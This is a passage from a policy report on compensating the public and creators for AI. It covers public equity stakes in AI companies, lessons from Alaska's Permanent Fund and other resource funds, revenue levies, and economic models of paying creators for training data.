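| Trump | National interest | Not settled | Not settled |
| Anthropic | Public benefit, with job losses as an example | Not disclosed | Whoever Anthropic chooses |

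With half of the votes, the commissioners could block any decision that needed a majority, but they would need another shareholder's support to pass one. Their directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, even at the expense of profits. Other shareholders could not sue them for doing so. The commission would publish its votes at least every three months, so citizens could see whether it had voted against a product launch, though they could not vote on it themselves.

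Public ownership does not always bring this much influence. When the US government took its stake in Intel in 2025, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the company's directors on most matters. A donated AI stake on those terms would pay each person a few dollars a year and give the public almost no say in what the company built.

### Would the government still regulate?

A government that profits from AI companies may hesitate to restrain them, a conflict raised in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). If a safety law reduced the value of AI companies by 10%, everyone's payment under Sanders's plan would fall by about $103 a year, and the companies would make sure voters knew. With a 5% stake in Anthropic alone, the same fall would cost each person $1.10. A stake large enough to pay people a meaningful amount would therefore create a much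 greater temptation to go easy on the companies.

The government already has an interest in company profits, because it taxes them. The federal government takes $21 of every $100 that an American company earns in taxable profit. If the company paid the remaining $79 to shareholders, a 5% public stake would raise the public's total to just under $25, and a 50% stake would raise it to about $60. A donated 5% stake would therefore change the government's incentives little. Sanders's 50% stake would make the public by far the largest beneficiary of AI profits, and cheques would make that interest much more visible than a tax does.

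American states have faced this conflict with tobacco. In a 1998 settlement, the largest cigarette companies agreed to pay most states a yearly amount that depends partly on cigarette sales. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a ruling over "light" cigarettes. The company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. Attorneys general from more than thirty states asked for a smaller bond, and the judge reduced it. The payments gave states a reason to keep the company out of bankruptcy, but in the same years many states still raised cigarette taxes and banned smoking in workplaces and restaurants.

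If AI followed the same pattern, the danger would be greatest when a large developer was about to fail or faced a penalty big enough to ruin it. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund to bail out AI companies, which helps, but Congress could still rescue them with other money.

The risk of protecting incumbents depends on which companies the government holds shares in. If it held shares only in OpenAI, it would gain whenever OpenAI took customers from a rival, and might write rules or award contracts to favor OpenAI. Sanders's fund would own half of every large AI company, so the government would have less reason to prefer one to another. The fund would still lose money when customers moved to a foreign developer, a free open model or a start-up too small to owe the tax. A government worried about the fund might be too quick to call such competitors unsafe. A broad index fund would give the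 government the least reason to protect AI developers, because the fund would also own shares in their customers, which benefit from cheaper AI.

Supporters of public ownership reply that it gives the government more control. A regulator may learn about a dangerous model after its release, while a director can ask about it months earlier and vote against releasing it. Sanders's directors would also be free to put safety ahead of profit. This is a good reply as long as the commissioners want to use their power. If a president and Congress cared mainly about the cheques, they could appoint commissioners who felt the same, and those commissioners could cite the goal of financial solvency to justify their choices.

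American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that directors who share the same goals across companies would tend to vote alike and could weaken competition. American antitrust law generally forbids one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors. Sanders's bill bans the commission from using its votes to coordinate how rival companies compete, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce the ban.

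If someone did enforce the ban, it could hinder safety. A company that delays a risky model may lose customers to competitors that don't delay theirs, so a common owner could help most by making all the companies delay together. But that might count as coordinating their competitive conduct. Legislators who want public ownership to make advanced AI safer would need an explicit exception for safety decisions, or a regulator that can impose the same delay on every company.

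Sanders's plan would control AI companies through regulation as well as shareholders' votes. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) criticizes it for creating an entirely new regulatory regime for the industry. Separate regulation is an advantage for someone who worries that public ownership will weaken oversight, particularly if the regulator does not answer to the people who manage the fund.

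### Shares as insurance

Companies may offer shares to avoid something worse. Sanders told Altman that a voluntary offer of 5% of profits amounted to buying off the public, according to The Next Web. When Anthropic announced its fund, the AI researcher Gary Marcus accused the company of "trying to curry public favor while still holding control".

The arithmetic makes this suspicion reasonable. A company that fears losing half of its equity to a tax breaks even on giving away 5% if the gift lowers the chance of the tax by ten percentage points. If it fears a rule that would reduce its value by a fifth, the gift has to lower the chance of that rule by 25 points. Goodwill among voters and officials might be worth that much, although few people in Washington thought Sanders's bill had close to a 10% chance of passing in 2026.

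The timing of OpenAI's offer partly supports the company. If its talks with the White House had lasted more than a year by July 2026, they began well before Sanders published his bill. But Trump had already suggested a national wealth fund by then, and a company can want to share its gains and still hope for favorable treatment in return.

The terms of a gift of shares matter more than the company's motives for giving them. Once a government owns the shares, it can regulate the company as strictly as before, so a completed gift gives the company little protection. A promise of future shares gives it more, because the government may lose the next instalment if legislators pass a strict law. Anthropic's board can decide whether to add 2% each time the company grows by half. Unlike a fixed schedule, that discretion would give a future government something to lose by offending the company, whatever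 the board intends.

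## What resource funds show about lasting public support

Governments have run public funds on oil, gas and mineral revenue for decades. Raghavan and Schneier modelled their AI Dividend on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays cash to almost every resident of the state. Alaska has been through many of the events that lasting public support would have to survive, including oil price crashes, changes of governor and a deep cut in the payments.

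### How Alaskan oil becomes a cheque

Alaska owns the land above the Prudhoe Bay oil field, so oil companies owe the state royalties, an owner's share of the oil's value. In 1976 Alaskans voted 75,588 to 38,518 for a constitutional amendment to save part of this money, according to *Fiscal Policy* (Johnston, 2026), an account of an April 2026 forum in Anchorage. The amendment puts at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The legislature can spend the fund's investment income, but nobody can spend the principal without another amendment.

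The amendment does not mention a dividend. *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (Goldsmith, 2010) explains that Governor Jay Hammond, who had proposed the fund, wanted one because, as a commercial fisherman, he had seen most of the benefits of a public resource go to people from outside the state. Hammond also expected recipients to guard the fund against politicians and hoped for a "militant ring" of them, according to *The Opportunity Costs of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (Marks, 2017).

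His first plan would have paid adults $50 for each year they had lived in Alaska, up to 25 years. The US Supreme Court struck it down because it treated newer residents unequally. In 1982 the legislature switched to equal payments for adults and children, starting at $1,000.

Alaska law still contains a formula for the dividend. Suppose the fund's net income over five years is $22 billion. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, which manages the fund, takes 21% of that, or $4.62 billion, which is slightly more than one average year's income. Half of this, $2.31 billion, is for dividends, so if 600,000 people qualify, each is due $3,850. Averaging over five years keeps one bad year in the stock market from wiping out the payment.

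A person who has received every dividend has collected about $54,000 in 43 years, or roughly $1,250 a year.

### The 1999 vote and the 2016 veto

In September 1999, after a fall in oil prices, Governor Tony Knowles and most legislators asked voters whether the state could use some of the fund's earnings to balance its budget. The plan would have kept the dividend, at $1,700 that year and the next and about $1,340 after that, with no income tax, according to the full question reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Alaska Permanent Fund to Balance State Budget Advisory Question (1999)*. About 83% voted no. Alaskans already paid no state income tax or sales tax, according to Deseret News' *Alaska voters reject plan to tap trust fund*. The vote was only advisory, but it frightened politicians for years. In 2010 Goldsmith wrote that no legislator would suggest a smaller dividend, for fear of losing every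 election afterwards.

In 2016, after an oil price crash had left Alaska with a large budget deficit, the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends under the formula. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, so each recipient got $1,022.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the legislature to reserve the fund's income for dividends by a permanent law, so that governors could not veto the money each year. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State* (Winfree, 2017). It explained that the state constitution forbids reserving revenue for a special purpose, and that the 1976 exception covers royalties going into the fund but not income coming out of it. The dividend therefore has to compete with schools and roads for money every year, regardless of the formula.

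In 2018 the legislature began using the fund's earnings for public services as well as dividends. It can now draw up to 5% of the fund's average value over five years. According to APFC's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*, the draw for the current budget year is $4 billion, and these draws supply more than 66% of the state's general revenue. A dividend under the formula would cost nearly $2.5 billion, more than 60% of this year's draw.

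Mike Dunleavy was elected governor of Alaska in 2018 after promising full dividends, and the next year he proposed deep cuts to schools and the state university. *Alaska Public Policy Issues* (2019), a survey from that May, found that 54% of respondents were convinced by the argument that paying dividends while cutting services such as education was short-sighted. Legislators have argued over the size of the dividend every year since.

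In December 2025 Dunleavy proposed a dividend of about $3,800 for 2026 and a $1.8 billion withdrawal from savings. In April 2026 the state House voted 21 to 19 for a budget with a $1,500 dividend (Smith 2026, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*). Senate leaders wanted $1,000, and one of them, Bert Stedman, asked whether people wanted a school for their children or large cheques (KYUK, *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices*). The final payment was $1,200, including $200 of energy relief, which is less than a third of what the formula would have paid (Permanent Fund Dividend Division 2026, *2026 PFD Amount*). Schools also received $115 million because war had raised the state's oil revenue (Smith 2026, *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus*).

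### Who guards what

Hammond's plan to create defenders for the fund worked, at least at first. Goldsmith thinks that without them, special interests could easily have spent the earnings or persuaded politicians to invest the principal in unprofitable projects. But many of these defenders now care more about the cheque than about the fund.

The fund includes an earnings reserve of about $12 billion, which legislators can spend by a simple majority. A proposed amendment would merge the reserve with the protected principal and limit how much the state could withdraw each year. Every speaker who addressed the idea at the Anchorage forum supported some form of it, and it has come within one vote of reaching the ballot. Larry Persily, a journalist who spoke there, explained that it keeps failing because legislators who want a constitutional right to the dividend block any amendment that leaves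 it out, while their opponents block any amendment that includes it. Hammond designed the dividend to protect the fund, but the dispute over it has so far prevented this additional protection.

The dividend also competes with public services for state money. *Alaska's Biggest Fiscal Hurdle* (Hall, 2026) compares the $685 million that the state budgeted for dividends in one year with $180 million for roads, buildings and other capital projects. Alaska has a $2.4 billion backlog of repairs. Carolyn Hall, a member of the state House, wants to pause the dividend until the state can afford it, though she accepts that this would hurt. She credits the dividend with reducing poverty by 20% and calls it a lifeline in rural Alaska. Cutting it by $1,000 takes 5% of the income of someone who lives on $20,000 a year and 0.5% from someone who earns $200,000. An income tax could raise the same amount without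 taking anything from the person living on $20,000.

Will Stapp, a Republican legislator, defended the dividend at the same forum as a restraint on government. Legislators have to justify each spending plan to the people whose cheques it would shrink. He had supported the $1,500 dividend as the most the state could sustain without more cuts, and voters sent him abusive messages, some violent in tone.

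Stapp's argument assumes that voters can see the trade-off, and many apparently can't. He described a constituent who asked why his child's elementary school was closing if the legislature had taken the dividend to pay for education. Angela Rodell, who ran the fund from 2015 to 2021, blamed this partly on how the state handled the 2016 veto. The state never told people what their missing $1,000 had paid for. She thought it should have tied the money to something specific, such as education, and explained this clearly.

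### What Alaskans say about the dividend

*Executive Summary of Findings from a Survey of Alaska Voters* (Harstad, 2017) reports the most detailed survey of Alaskans' attachment to the dividend. The Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash payments, commissioned the survey. Of 1,004 voters, 40% said that the dividend had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference to their lives, and 79% agreed that the cheques were an important source of income in their community, up from 48% in a 1984 survey.

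Harstad also repeated a 1984 question about whether, if the state ran short of money, people would rather keep the dividend and pay income tax or end the dividend and avoid the tax. In 1984, 29% chose to keep the dividend and 71% chose to end it. By 2017, 64% chose to keep it. The earlier survey covered all adults and the later one only voters, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain so large a change. People seem to have become much more attached to the dividend after 35 years of payments.

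Voters also rated reasons for protecting the dividend from 0 to 10. The table shows how many gave each reason at least 7.

| Reason | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| It helps struggling families | 74% |
| It treats all Alaskans equally | 70% |
| It is the fairest way to share the fund's earnings | 65% |
| It repays Alaskans for oil that is rightfully theirs | 59% |
| People can count on it every year | 48% |
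| The money basically comes from the oil companies | 39% |

Equal treatment persuaded more people than ownership of the oil did, so an AI dividend might appeal to people who have never thought about whether companies owe them for their data. But ownership still persuaded a majority (59%), and Johnston reports Stapp's view that Alaska's dividend has lasted politically because most Alaskans see it as their share of minerals they own together.

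Other polls suggest the attachment has limits. *Oil Taxes, Rural Subsistence, Public School Funding* (Katz-Brown, 2025) reports on a poll of 1,008 likely voters. If the state had another $100 million, 54% would spend it on schools and 38% on dividends. Yet a dividend of $1,000 or less was unpopular by 23 percentage points, and an income tax by 37 points. In a 2021 poll covered by The Cordova Times, respondents split 48% to 48% on guaranteeing the dividend in the constitution if that meant cutting spending, and 53% opposed the guarantee if it meant new taxes.

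Poll results on the dividend depend heavily on how the question is worded. The Alaska Current (2015) compared two polls on capping the dividend, which found 55% and 46% support. Harstad made people choose between a tax and the end of the dividend, whereas Katz-Brown let them reject an income tax and a small dividend separately. Many rejected both, and a legislature that followed both preferences could not balance its budget.

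People may also react differently to a smaller payment depending on why it shrank. In 2009, after the financial crisis, a known formula reduced the dividend by 37% from a record level. Goldsmith wrote the following year that such swings did not concern recipients, who understood that the payment varied with the fund's earnings. A politician's decision to cut the dividend in 2016 still angers people ten years later. Adam Crum, a Republican candidate for governor in 2026, told Alaska Watchman (2026) that the cut "broke trust", and called the yearly argument over the amount a "circus". The 2016 cut was larger, so the comparison isn't perfect, but an AI dividend would probably survive a fall in the stock market more easily than a cut made by politicians.

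### Did the dividend win support for oil?

Alaskans can value the dividend without accepting the oil industry that funds it. No study appears to isolate the dividend's effect on support for oil development, and such a study would be hard to do. Goldsmith notes that almost every Alaskan receives the dividend, which leaves no comparable group without it. Alaska also abolished its income tax at about the time the dividend began, and oil accounts for a third of the state's jobs, directly and indirectly, so Alaskans who support the industry may do so because of taxes or jobs rather than the dividend.

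Polls on oil and gas projects do not separate these reasons. According to *An analysis of the Alaska Survey Research poll released May 17, 2026* (2026), 67.5% of Alaskan adults supported a planned gas pipeline. Most adults in a state with a dividend can therefore favour a fossil fuel project, but the poll does not show that the dividend is the reason.

The cheque depends only weakly on new drilling. If a new field paid the state $1 billion in royalties, the constitution would require the state to deposit at least $250 million in the fund. At 5% a year, $250 million would yield $12.5 million, or about $21 for each of 600,000 recipients, even if all of it went to dividends. If oil production stopped, the fund would still earn money from its shares and property.

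The dividend has not made Alaskans hostile to oil, but many still want a larger share of the profits. When Harstad asked voters to choose between halving the dividend and reducing $1 billion in tax credits for oil and gas companies, 72% chose to reduce the credits and 17% to halve the dividend. Katz-Brown found 61% support for higher oil taxes. In 2020, however, Alaskans voted down an oil tax increase by about 58% to 42%, after a campaign in which the industry heavily outspent its opponents.

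### Funds that pay no cheques

Most resource funds, including the largest, Norway's, spend their money through government budgets. The Norwegian state takes most of the profit from its offshore oil and gas through a 78% tax and its own stakes in fields and companies, and puts its net petroleum revenue into the fund. The fund invests only abroad so that oil money does not overheat the Norwegian economy.

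Since 2001 a rule has limited how much Norway's government spends from the fund. Over time, it should spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. The estimate was 4% a year until 2017, when the government lowered it to 3%. The government can spend more in a recession and should spend less in a boom. If the fund is worth $2 trillion, 3% is $60 billion a year, or more than $10,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. They receive it through hospitals, pensions and lower taxes.

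| Fund | Approximate value | Value per resident | Where the spending goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | $2 trillion | $357,000 | National budget |
| Alaska | $89 billion | $121,000 | State budget and dividends |
| Wyoming | $12 billion | $20,000 | State budget |
| New Mexico | $33 billion | $15,000 | Schools, early childhood education and other public institutions |

Norway's rule is a political agreement that no court can enforce, yet it has lasted better than Alaska's dividend formula, which is still law. The Progress Party spent years in opposition demanding that the state use more of the oil money. After it joined the government in 2013, its own finance minister lowered the spending limit to 3%. Durable public consent requires this kind of acceptance across a change of government.

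Trust probably explains much of the difference. Norwegians trust their government more than people in most rich countries trust theirs, and anyone can look up every company the fund invests in. But Norway had honest institutions and good public services before it found oil, so the fund may have benefited from existing trust more than it created new trust. A government that people already suspect of favouring AI companies could not expect the same patience.

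The fund has not ended the argument about oil either. Environmental groups sued the Norwegian state over new Arctic drilling licences and lost in the Supreme Court in 2020. People can approve of how a country saves its oil money and still oppose further extraction.

Wyoming's fund, set up in the 1970s, shows that a fund can last without cheques even in a less trusting country. Rodell told the forum that the state spends 5% of the fund's average value each year on ordinary state services. Wyoming has no income tax, and it avoids the yearly fights that Alaska has over its fund. Residents benefit personally through taxes they don't pay, but few are likely to connect this with the fund.

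New Mexico's fund dates from 1912 and had long paid out 5% of its value each year. In 2022 voters agreed to raise this to 6.25% and reserved most of the extra money for early childhood education. The increase stops automatically if the fund falls below $17 billion. The state told people before the vote what the money would fund, which Alaska failed to do in 2016. Parents and nursery teachers now have a reason to defend the spending, much as Alaskans defend their cheques, an effect political scientists would call policy feedback.

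### Alberta's savings and Mongolia's promises

A fund that sends residents no cheques can also lose value. The Canadian province of Alberta started one in 1976, the same year as Alaska, and at first saved 30% of its oil and gas revenue. It halved the share in the early 1980s, began spending the fund's income on its ordinary budget, and stopped regular deposits in 1987. The fund held about C$12 billion then and less than C$20 billion in 2015, so inflation had reduced its real value. Goldsmith cites the fund's early investments as an example of special interests controlling policy.

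In 2006, when oil revenue was high, Alberta paid each resident C$400. It did this only once, which gave residents no lasting reason to protect the province's oil fund. Norway protected its fund without sending cheques, so the lack of regular payments cannot fully explain why Alberta failed to protect its own. Successive Alberta governments used the oil money to keep taxes low, and voters kept electing them.

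Mongolia promised its citizens cash before it had the money. In the 2008 election, one main party offered every citizen a million tugriks from future mining revenue and the other offered 1.5 million, well over $1,000 at the time. The new government set up a fund in 2009 and began to pay people in instalments, partly with money that a Chinese company had advanced for coal not yet mined. The payments fuelled inflation, and the government ended universal payments in 2012. Five years later the country needed an international rescue loan.

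Mongolians had also received shares in a large state coal company. In December 2022, thousands of people protested in the capital's main square against the alleged theft of export coal, much of it from that company's mines. Owning shares did not make them trust the people who ran the industry, and may have given them another reason to be angry about the missing money.

### Where AI differs from oil

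Alaska could demand royalties because it owned the land. Goldsmith estimated that companies had taken about $500 billion worth of oil from state land by 2010, and that the state had collected about $150 billion of that value. The public has no such legal ownership of AI models. Supporters of an AI dividend can argue that the models contain a common inheritance, but a legislature would have to turn that argument into a legal claim, and companies would contest it.

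Royalties also arrive as soon as oil flows, even in years when the oil company makes a loss. At Prudhoe Bay the basic royalty is one eighth of the oil's value, roughly ten times the rate reported for Mistral's AI levy. A percentage of AI revenue would also bring in money before developers made a profit, but it could not safely be as high. Prudhoe Bay was so productive that companies could pay the royalty and heavy taxes and still make large profits. AI developers may have to spend most of their revenue on the next model, and competition could pass much of the gain to customers as lower prices. A government that promised cheques from AI profits today would be promising money it had not yet received, much as Mongolia's parties did in 2008, whereas Alaska was already collecting oil royalties when it paid its first dividend in 1982.

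Unlike an oil company, which cannot move a field such as Prudhoe Bay, an AI company can train its models and register its patents in another country. This makes a tax on its profits easier to escape than a levy on its sales.

The size of the fund is another problem. Sanders's proposed $7 trillion fund would hold about $20,600 per American, roughly what Wyoming's fund holds per resident. Alaska's fund holds nearly six times as much per resident, and the state's 5% draw from it this year is about $5,400 per resident. Alaska still struggles to pay each resident a $1,000 dividend because it needs the rest of the money for schools and police.

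The Alaska Permanent Fund is invested in shares, bonds and property around the world, so an oil crash does not empty it. A fund that held only shares in AI companies would have no such protection if the AI industry crashed.

The greatest difference between resource funds and AI compensation may be their industries' effect on jobs. Most Alaskans received a dividend funded by an industry that had also created jobs and made the state richer. AI may instead eliminate people's jobs and leave them with a dividend worth a small fraction of their old wages. No resource fund has had to win support from large numbers of people who lost their jobs to the industry that finances it.

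## What each scheme would yield and who would bear the cost

The sums that proposals for collective payment would yield are hard to compare because the proposals use different bases, from generated words to company shares. To make comparison easier, the table uses an imaginary country with 340 million residents, including 8 million creators, and an AI industry with $200 billion in yearly sales and a market value of $4 trillion. It shows what each person would get, before administrative costs, if the money went to all residents, to creators alone, or to 100,000 people who had lost their jobs to AI.

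| Scheme | Yearly yield | Each resident | Each creator | Each of 100,000 displaced workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% levy on sales | $3 billion | $9 | $375 | $30,000 |
| 5% public stake, paying out 5% a year | $10 billion | $29 | $1,250 | $100,000 |
| Data dividend of $200 | $68 billion | $200 | $8,500 | $680,000 |
| 50% public stake, paying out 5% a year | $100 billion | $294 | $12,500 | $1 million |

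A 1.5% levy could replace the wages of many displaced workers or pay every resident about the price of one lunch a year. Only the two largest schemes would pay each resident more than $100. One would take about a third of the industry's sales, and the other would take half of its shares. The table has no row for a collective licence because its yield depends on negotiation. At $3,000 a book, the price in the Anthropic settlement, a licence for 500,000 books would raise a one-time $1.5 billion.

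A levy and public ownership each raise $2 billion a year per percentage point in this country. The amounts match only because 5% of the market value happens to equal a year's sales. If share prices halved, the public stakes would yield half as much, while the levy would raise the same amount as long as sales held up. Different people also bear the cost under each scheme.

### Who pays in the end

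Economists use "incidence" to mean who ultimately bears the cost of a charge, regardless of who hands over the money. Existing shareholders bear the cost of a donated stake, and the companies have little reason to raise prices because serving an extra customer costs no more than before.

A company that charges $20 a month would have to charge $20.30 to keep the same amount after a 1.5% levy on every sale. It can probably raise its price if all its rivals owe the levy too and none has much profit to spare. If customers can switch to a free open model, the company may have to absorb the 30 cents.

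If users bore the whole $3 billion, the average resident would pay about $9 a year. If the money went to creators, the nurse would pay her $9 and get none of it back.

The European Parliament's study bases its prediction that users would bear most of the cost of a royalty on a model by Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*. In this model, AI is worth more to users when developers can train on a wide range of existing works and when creators keep supplying new ones, because old data becomes less useful. Developers pay a percentage of their sales into a pool that finances new works. This raises prices, so some people stop using AI, but the remaining users get a better product.

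Peukert focuses on future works because no payment can increase the number of existing ones. On this reasoning, the forum user would get nothing for ten years of old posts. He cites studies of stock-photo sites that found the supply of human-made pictures fell by about a fifth after a site allowed AI training on its pictures or began to accept AI images. He compares four legal rules, using rough American figures to illustrate the model.

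| Rule | Works available for training | Payment to creators | Total benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | All | Royalty set by a regulator | $98.8 billion |
| Licensing market | Those whose owners agree | Negotiated royalty | $84.6 billion |
| Exception for training | All | None | $79.8 billion |
| Exception with an opt-out | All except those withdrawn | None | $73.9 billion |

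The EU's present rule resembles the exception with an opt-out, the worst of the four schemes. The statutory licence ranks first mainly because users gain $96.7 billion under it, compared with $54.9 billion in the licensing market. Creators' income after the cost of making new works falls from $32.2 billion in the licensing market to $3 million under the statutory licence, or 38 cents for each of 8 million creators, so a writers' union would have trouble recommending it to its members. Peukert intends this result because he wants the lowest royalty that keeps enough new works coming.

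In Peukert's simulation, the royalty takes about half of sales, with creators receiving $2.2 billion and AI companies keeping $2.3 billion. But his figures describe a much smaller industry than the imaginary country's, and he cites an estimate of only $7 billion for American AI revenue. In the imaginary country, a levy of 1.1% would raise $2.2 billion, which might be enough if the cost of sustaining new work had not grown along with the industry. Peukert advises regulators to err on the high side, because a royalty that is too low means fewer new works, while one that is slightly too high does little harm.

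Peukert's prediction about who pays depends partly on how he models prices. He assumes that serving another user costs nothing. In the standard textbook model with that assumption, a percentage royalty would not lead a company without rivals to raise its price, because the same price earns the most revenue whether the company keeps all of it or 90%. But Peukert uses a pricing rule under which prices rise with the royalty. Real AI companies pay for chips and electricity with every answer, so they would probably pass some of the royalty on to users, but the model cannot show how much.

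### How payment can cost a creator her customers

Compensation can also change what customers buy. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* models a site that sells pictures by two photographers, one better than the other, alongside images from an AI model trained on their pictures. Customers have different tastes and value a picture less the further it is from what they want. An AI image fits each customer's taste exactly, but its quality is only the average of the two photographers'.

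The site sets one price for human pictures and another for AI images. If a creator's income does not cover her costs, she leaves and takes her training data with her.

The table applies the paper's formulas to its example values, scaled to 1,000 customers. A perfectly matched picture is worth $70 from the stronger creator and $40 from the weaker one, and an AI image is worth $55. Creators receive 30% of the revenue from their own pictures. In the last column, they also split 30% of AI revenue equally.

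| | Before AI | AI, no payment for data | AI, with payment for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a human picture | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI image | – | $55 | $55 |
| Weaker creator's customers | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's customers | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Customers for AI images | – | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income | $1,031 | $516 | $7,631 |
| Stronger creator's income | $3,506 | $3,675 | $9,038 |
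| Value to customers above the price they pay | $9,813 | $6,209 | $281 |
| Site's profit | $10,588 | $42,892 | $38,894 |

Without payment for data, the weaker creator stays only if her sales cover her costs of $516. The AI would get worse if she left, so the site keeps human pictures cheap enough for her to sell 49 of them. Once she receives a share of AI revenue, she no longer needs those sales to stay, so the site raises the price of human pictures to $62.50. Nobody would pay that much for hers, and all her customers switch to AI. Her share of AI revenue still brings her nearly fifteen times what she earned before.

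The AI images are no better or cheaper than before. The total benefit to the site, the creators and the customers rises by about 5% because more customers get an image that suits their taste. But customers lose nearly all of their own gain. The site also earns less in this example, so it would pay for data only if the law required it. If the AI became as good as the stronger creator, she would lose all her customers too.

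The result depends heavily on creators being able to withdraw their data when they leave. If the site could keep using a departed creator's pictures, it would have less reason to protect her sales, even if it didn't have to compensate her. The site must also control the price of human work, which is possible for a picture library but not for OpenAI with novels. With only two creators, losing either one matters, but losing one would make little difference to a real library. If good prompts took enough effort to write, the weaker creator would keep some customers. The 30% share is also generous. At the same AI sales, a 1.5% levy would pay her $382, which is less than her costs.

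*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* bases its sharing rule on the Contributor Fund run by Shutterstock, a large picture library. Shutterstock licenses its library to AI developers and passes on part of the revenue to contributors in proportion to how much each contributed (Chaimanowong, 2026). A photographer with 10,000 pictures in a dataset would get a hundred times as much as one with 100, regardless of the pictures' quality.

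*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shutterstock signed several licences worth at least $10 million each in 2023 and 2024, while contributors accepted standard terms that gave it broad rights to reuse their work. A photographer who left might therefore be unable to take her data with her, although the model assumes she can. Even so, few other deals share revenue. Jia and colleagues found only six that did among 73 public data deals, and the one published amount was $2,500.

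Chaimanowong's own model gives a more hopeful result. Anyone can use AI to make content for a platform, so creators flood some subjects and neglect others. When the platform pays people whose work fills the gaps, both human output and its profit rise. The two models are compatible because the platforms pay for different reasons, one to keep its training data and the other to influence what people make. A law that simply required payment for data could have either effect, depending on the platform.

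### Extra pay for originality

*Market Design for AI* (Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, 2026) argues that creators who bargained separately would earn too little, even if negotiation cost nothing, because many works resemble one another. When one forum user sells her boiler advice, the developer also learns much of what other users could have taught it, so it offers them less. In the paper's model, where a single developer buys all the data, creators put in so little effort that the AI's answers are only half as precise as would be best for society.

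Original creators cut back the most. Someone who follows the crowd adds little that is new, so even an ideal system would not pay her to make a great effort. An original creator should make a great effort, but the developer pays her so little that her work is only about half as precise as it should be.

Farboodi and colleagues propose a collective body similar to ASCAP, which would set a minimum price on behalf of all creators. Developers would pay a low fee for the volume of data they used and a high fixed fee for access. Each creator *i* would then receive:

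$$\text{Payment}_i = (1-\tau)R_i + \gamma\,\sigma_i\,C_i$$

*R* is what her work earns from use, and τ is the share the body deducts for a common fund. The rest is a bonus, which depends on her originality score (σ), her production costs (*C*) and a weight the body chooses (γ).

Suppose the deduction is 10% and the weight is 0.5. A writer of familiar thrillers earns $1,000 from use, scores 0.1 for originality and has costs of $400, so she receives $900 plus a bonus of $20 (0.5 × 0.1 × $400). An experimental poet with the same costs earns $100 from use and scores 0.9, so he receives $90 plus a bonus of $180. The deductions raise $110 and the bonuses cost $200, so the developers' access fee pays the remaining $90.

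Somebody would have to score each work for originality, and authors would dispute the scores. Thriller writers could also outvote the poet and abolish his bonus, so Farboodi and colleagues are considering extra votes for original creators. They describe the design as preliminary and assume for now that the body has all the information it needs about its members.

### Paying only for proven losses

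The economist Joshua Gans would let developers train first and pay later, and only for serious harm. *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) assumes that developers cannot negotiate over the large number of works they use, and finds that a remedy after the fact can leave society better off than either full copyright or none. Under the plan Gans published in October, as described in *Involuntary Credit* (Brinsa, 2026), a creator whose loss exceeded a threshold could claim the difference between what she would have earned if the AI had never existed and what she did earn.

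If the threshold were $10,000, a novelist who earned $45,000 instead of $60,000 could recover the full $15,000. She would get nothing if she had lost $9,000, and the forum user would get nothing because she never earned money from her advice. The plan directs money to creators with large losses and gives developers a reason to avoid output that replaces those creators' work.

To win, the novelist would have to prove what would have happened without AI. If an expert charged $20,000, the proof would cost more than her claim was worth. Brinsa objects that creators would have to finance their own compensation out of incomes that had already fallen. This problem doesn't arise in Gans's model, where everyone can see each creator's loss once the AI is in use, but Gans concedes that in practice smaller creators "may struggle to obtain what they are owed".

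A collecting society could lower the cost of proving losses by doing it for a whole group. A $1 million study on behalf of 10,000 novelists would cost each of them $100. But the study would estimate average losses, so the payments would be more like shares of a levy than individual damages.

Brinsa also points out that a court could excuse training as fair use long before Congress created a right to claim losses. Creators would then have lost one remedy without getting the other. A levy might be easier to pass because, as Faivre and Cen (2026) note in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Congress can adopt major tax laws by a simple majority. Most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

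### Do payment duties protect the biggest developers?

A payment that a large developer can easily afford could bankrupt a start-up. The table compares a company with $50 billion in yearly sales to one with $10 million.

| Duty | Cost to the large developer | Share of its sales | Cost to the start-up | Share of its sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% levy | $750 million | 1.5% | $150,000 | 1.5% |
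| Fixed access fee of $20 million | $20 million | 0.04% | $20 million | 200% |
| Licence for 500,000 books at $3,000 each | $1.5 billion | 3% | $1.5 billion | 15,000% |

The high access fee that Farboodi and colleagues recommend would therefore need a discount for small developers. Finding rightsholders is also largely a fixed cost. Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs* describes the search for owners and permissions as daunting for the wealthiest AI companies and impossible for smaller competitors. In June 2026 EFF's Joe Mullin raised a similar objection on Techdirt to a California bill that would require developers to list the registered works they train on. EFF wants courts to treat training as fair use, but the objection is sound whether or not they do.

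Exclusive deals could shut out newcomers altogether. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) warn in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* that powerful technology companies are already locking up data this way. A statutory licence would prevent this because every developer could use the same works at the regulated rate.

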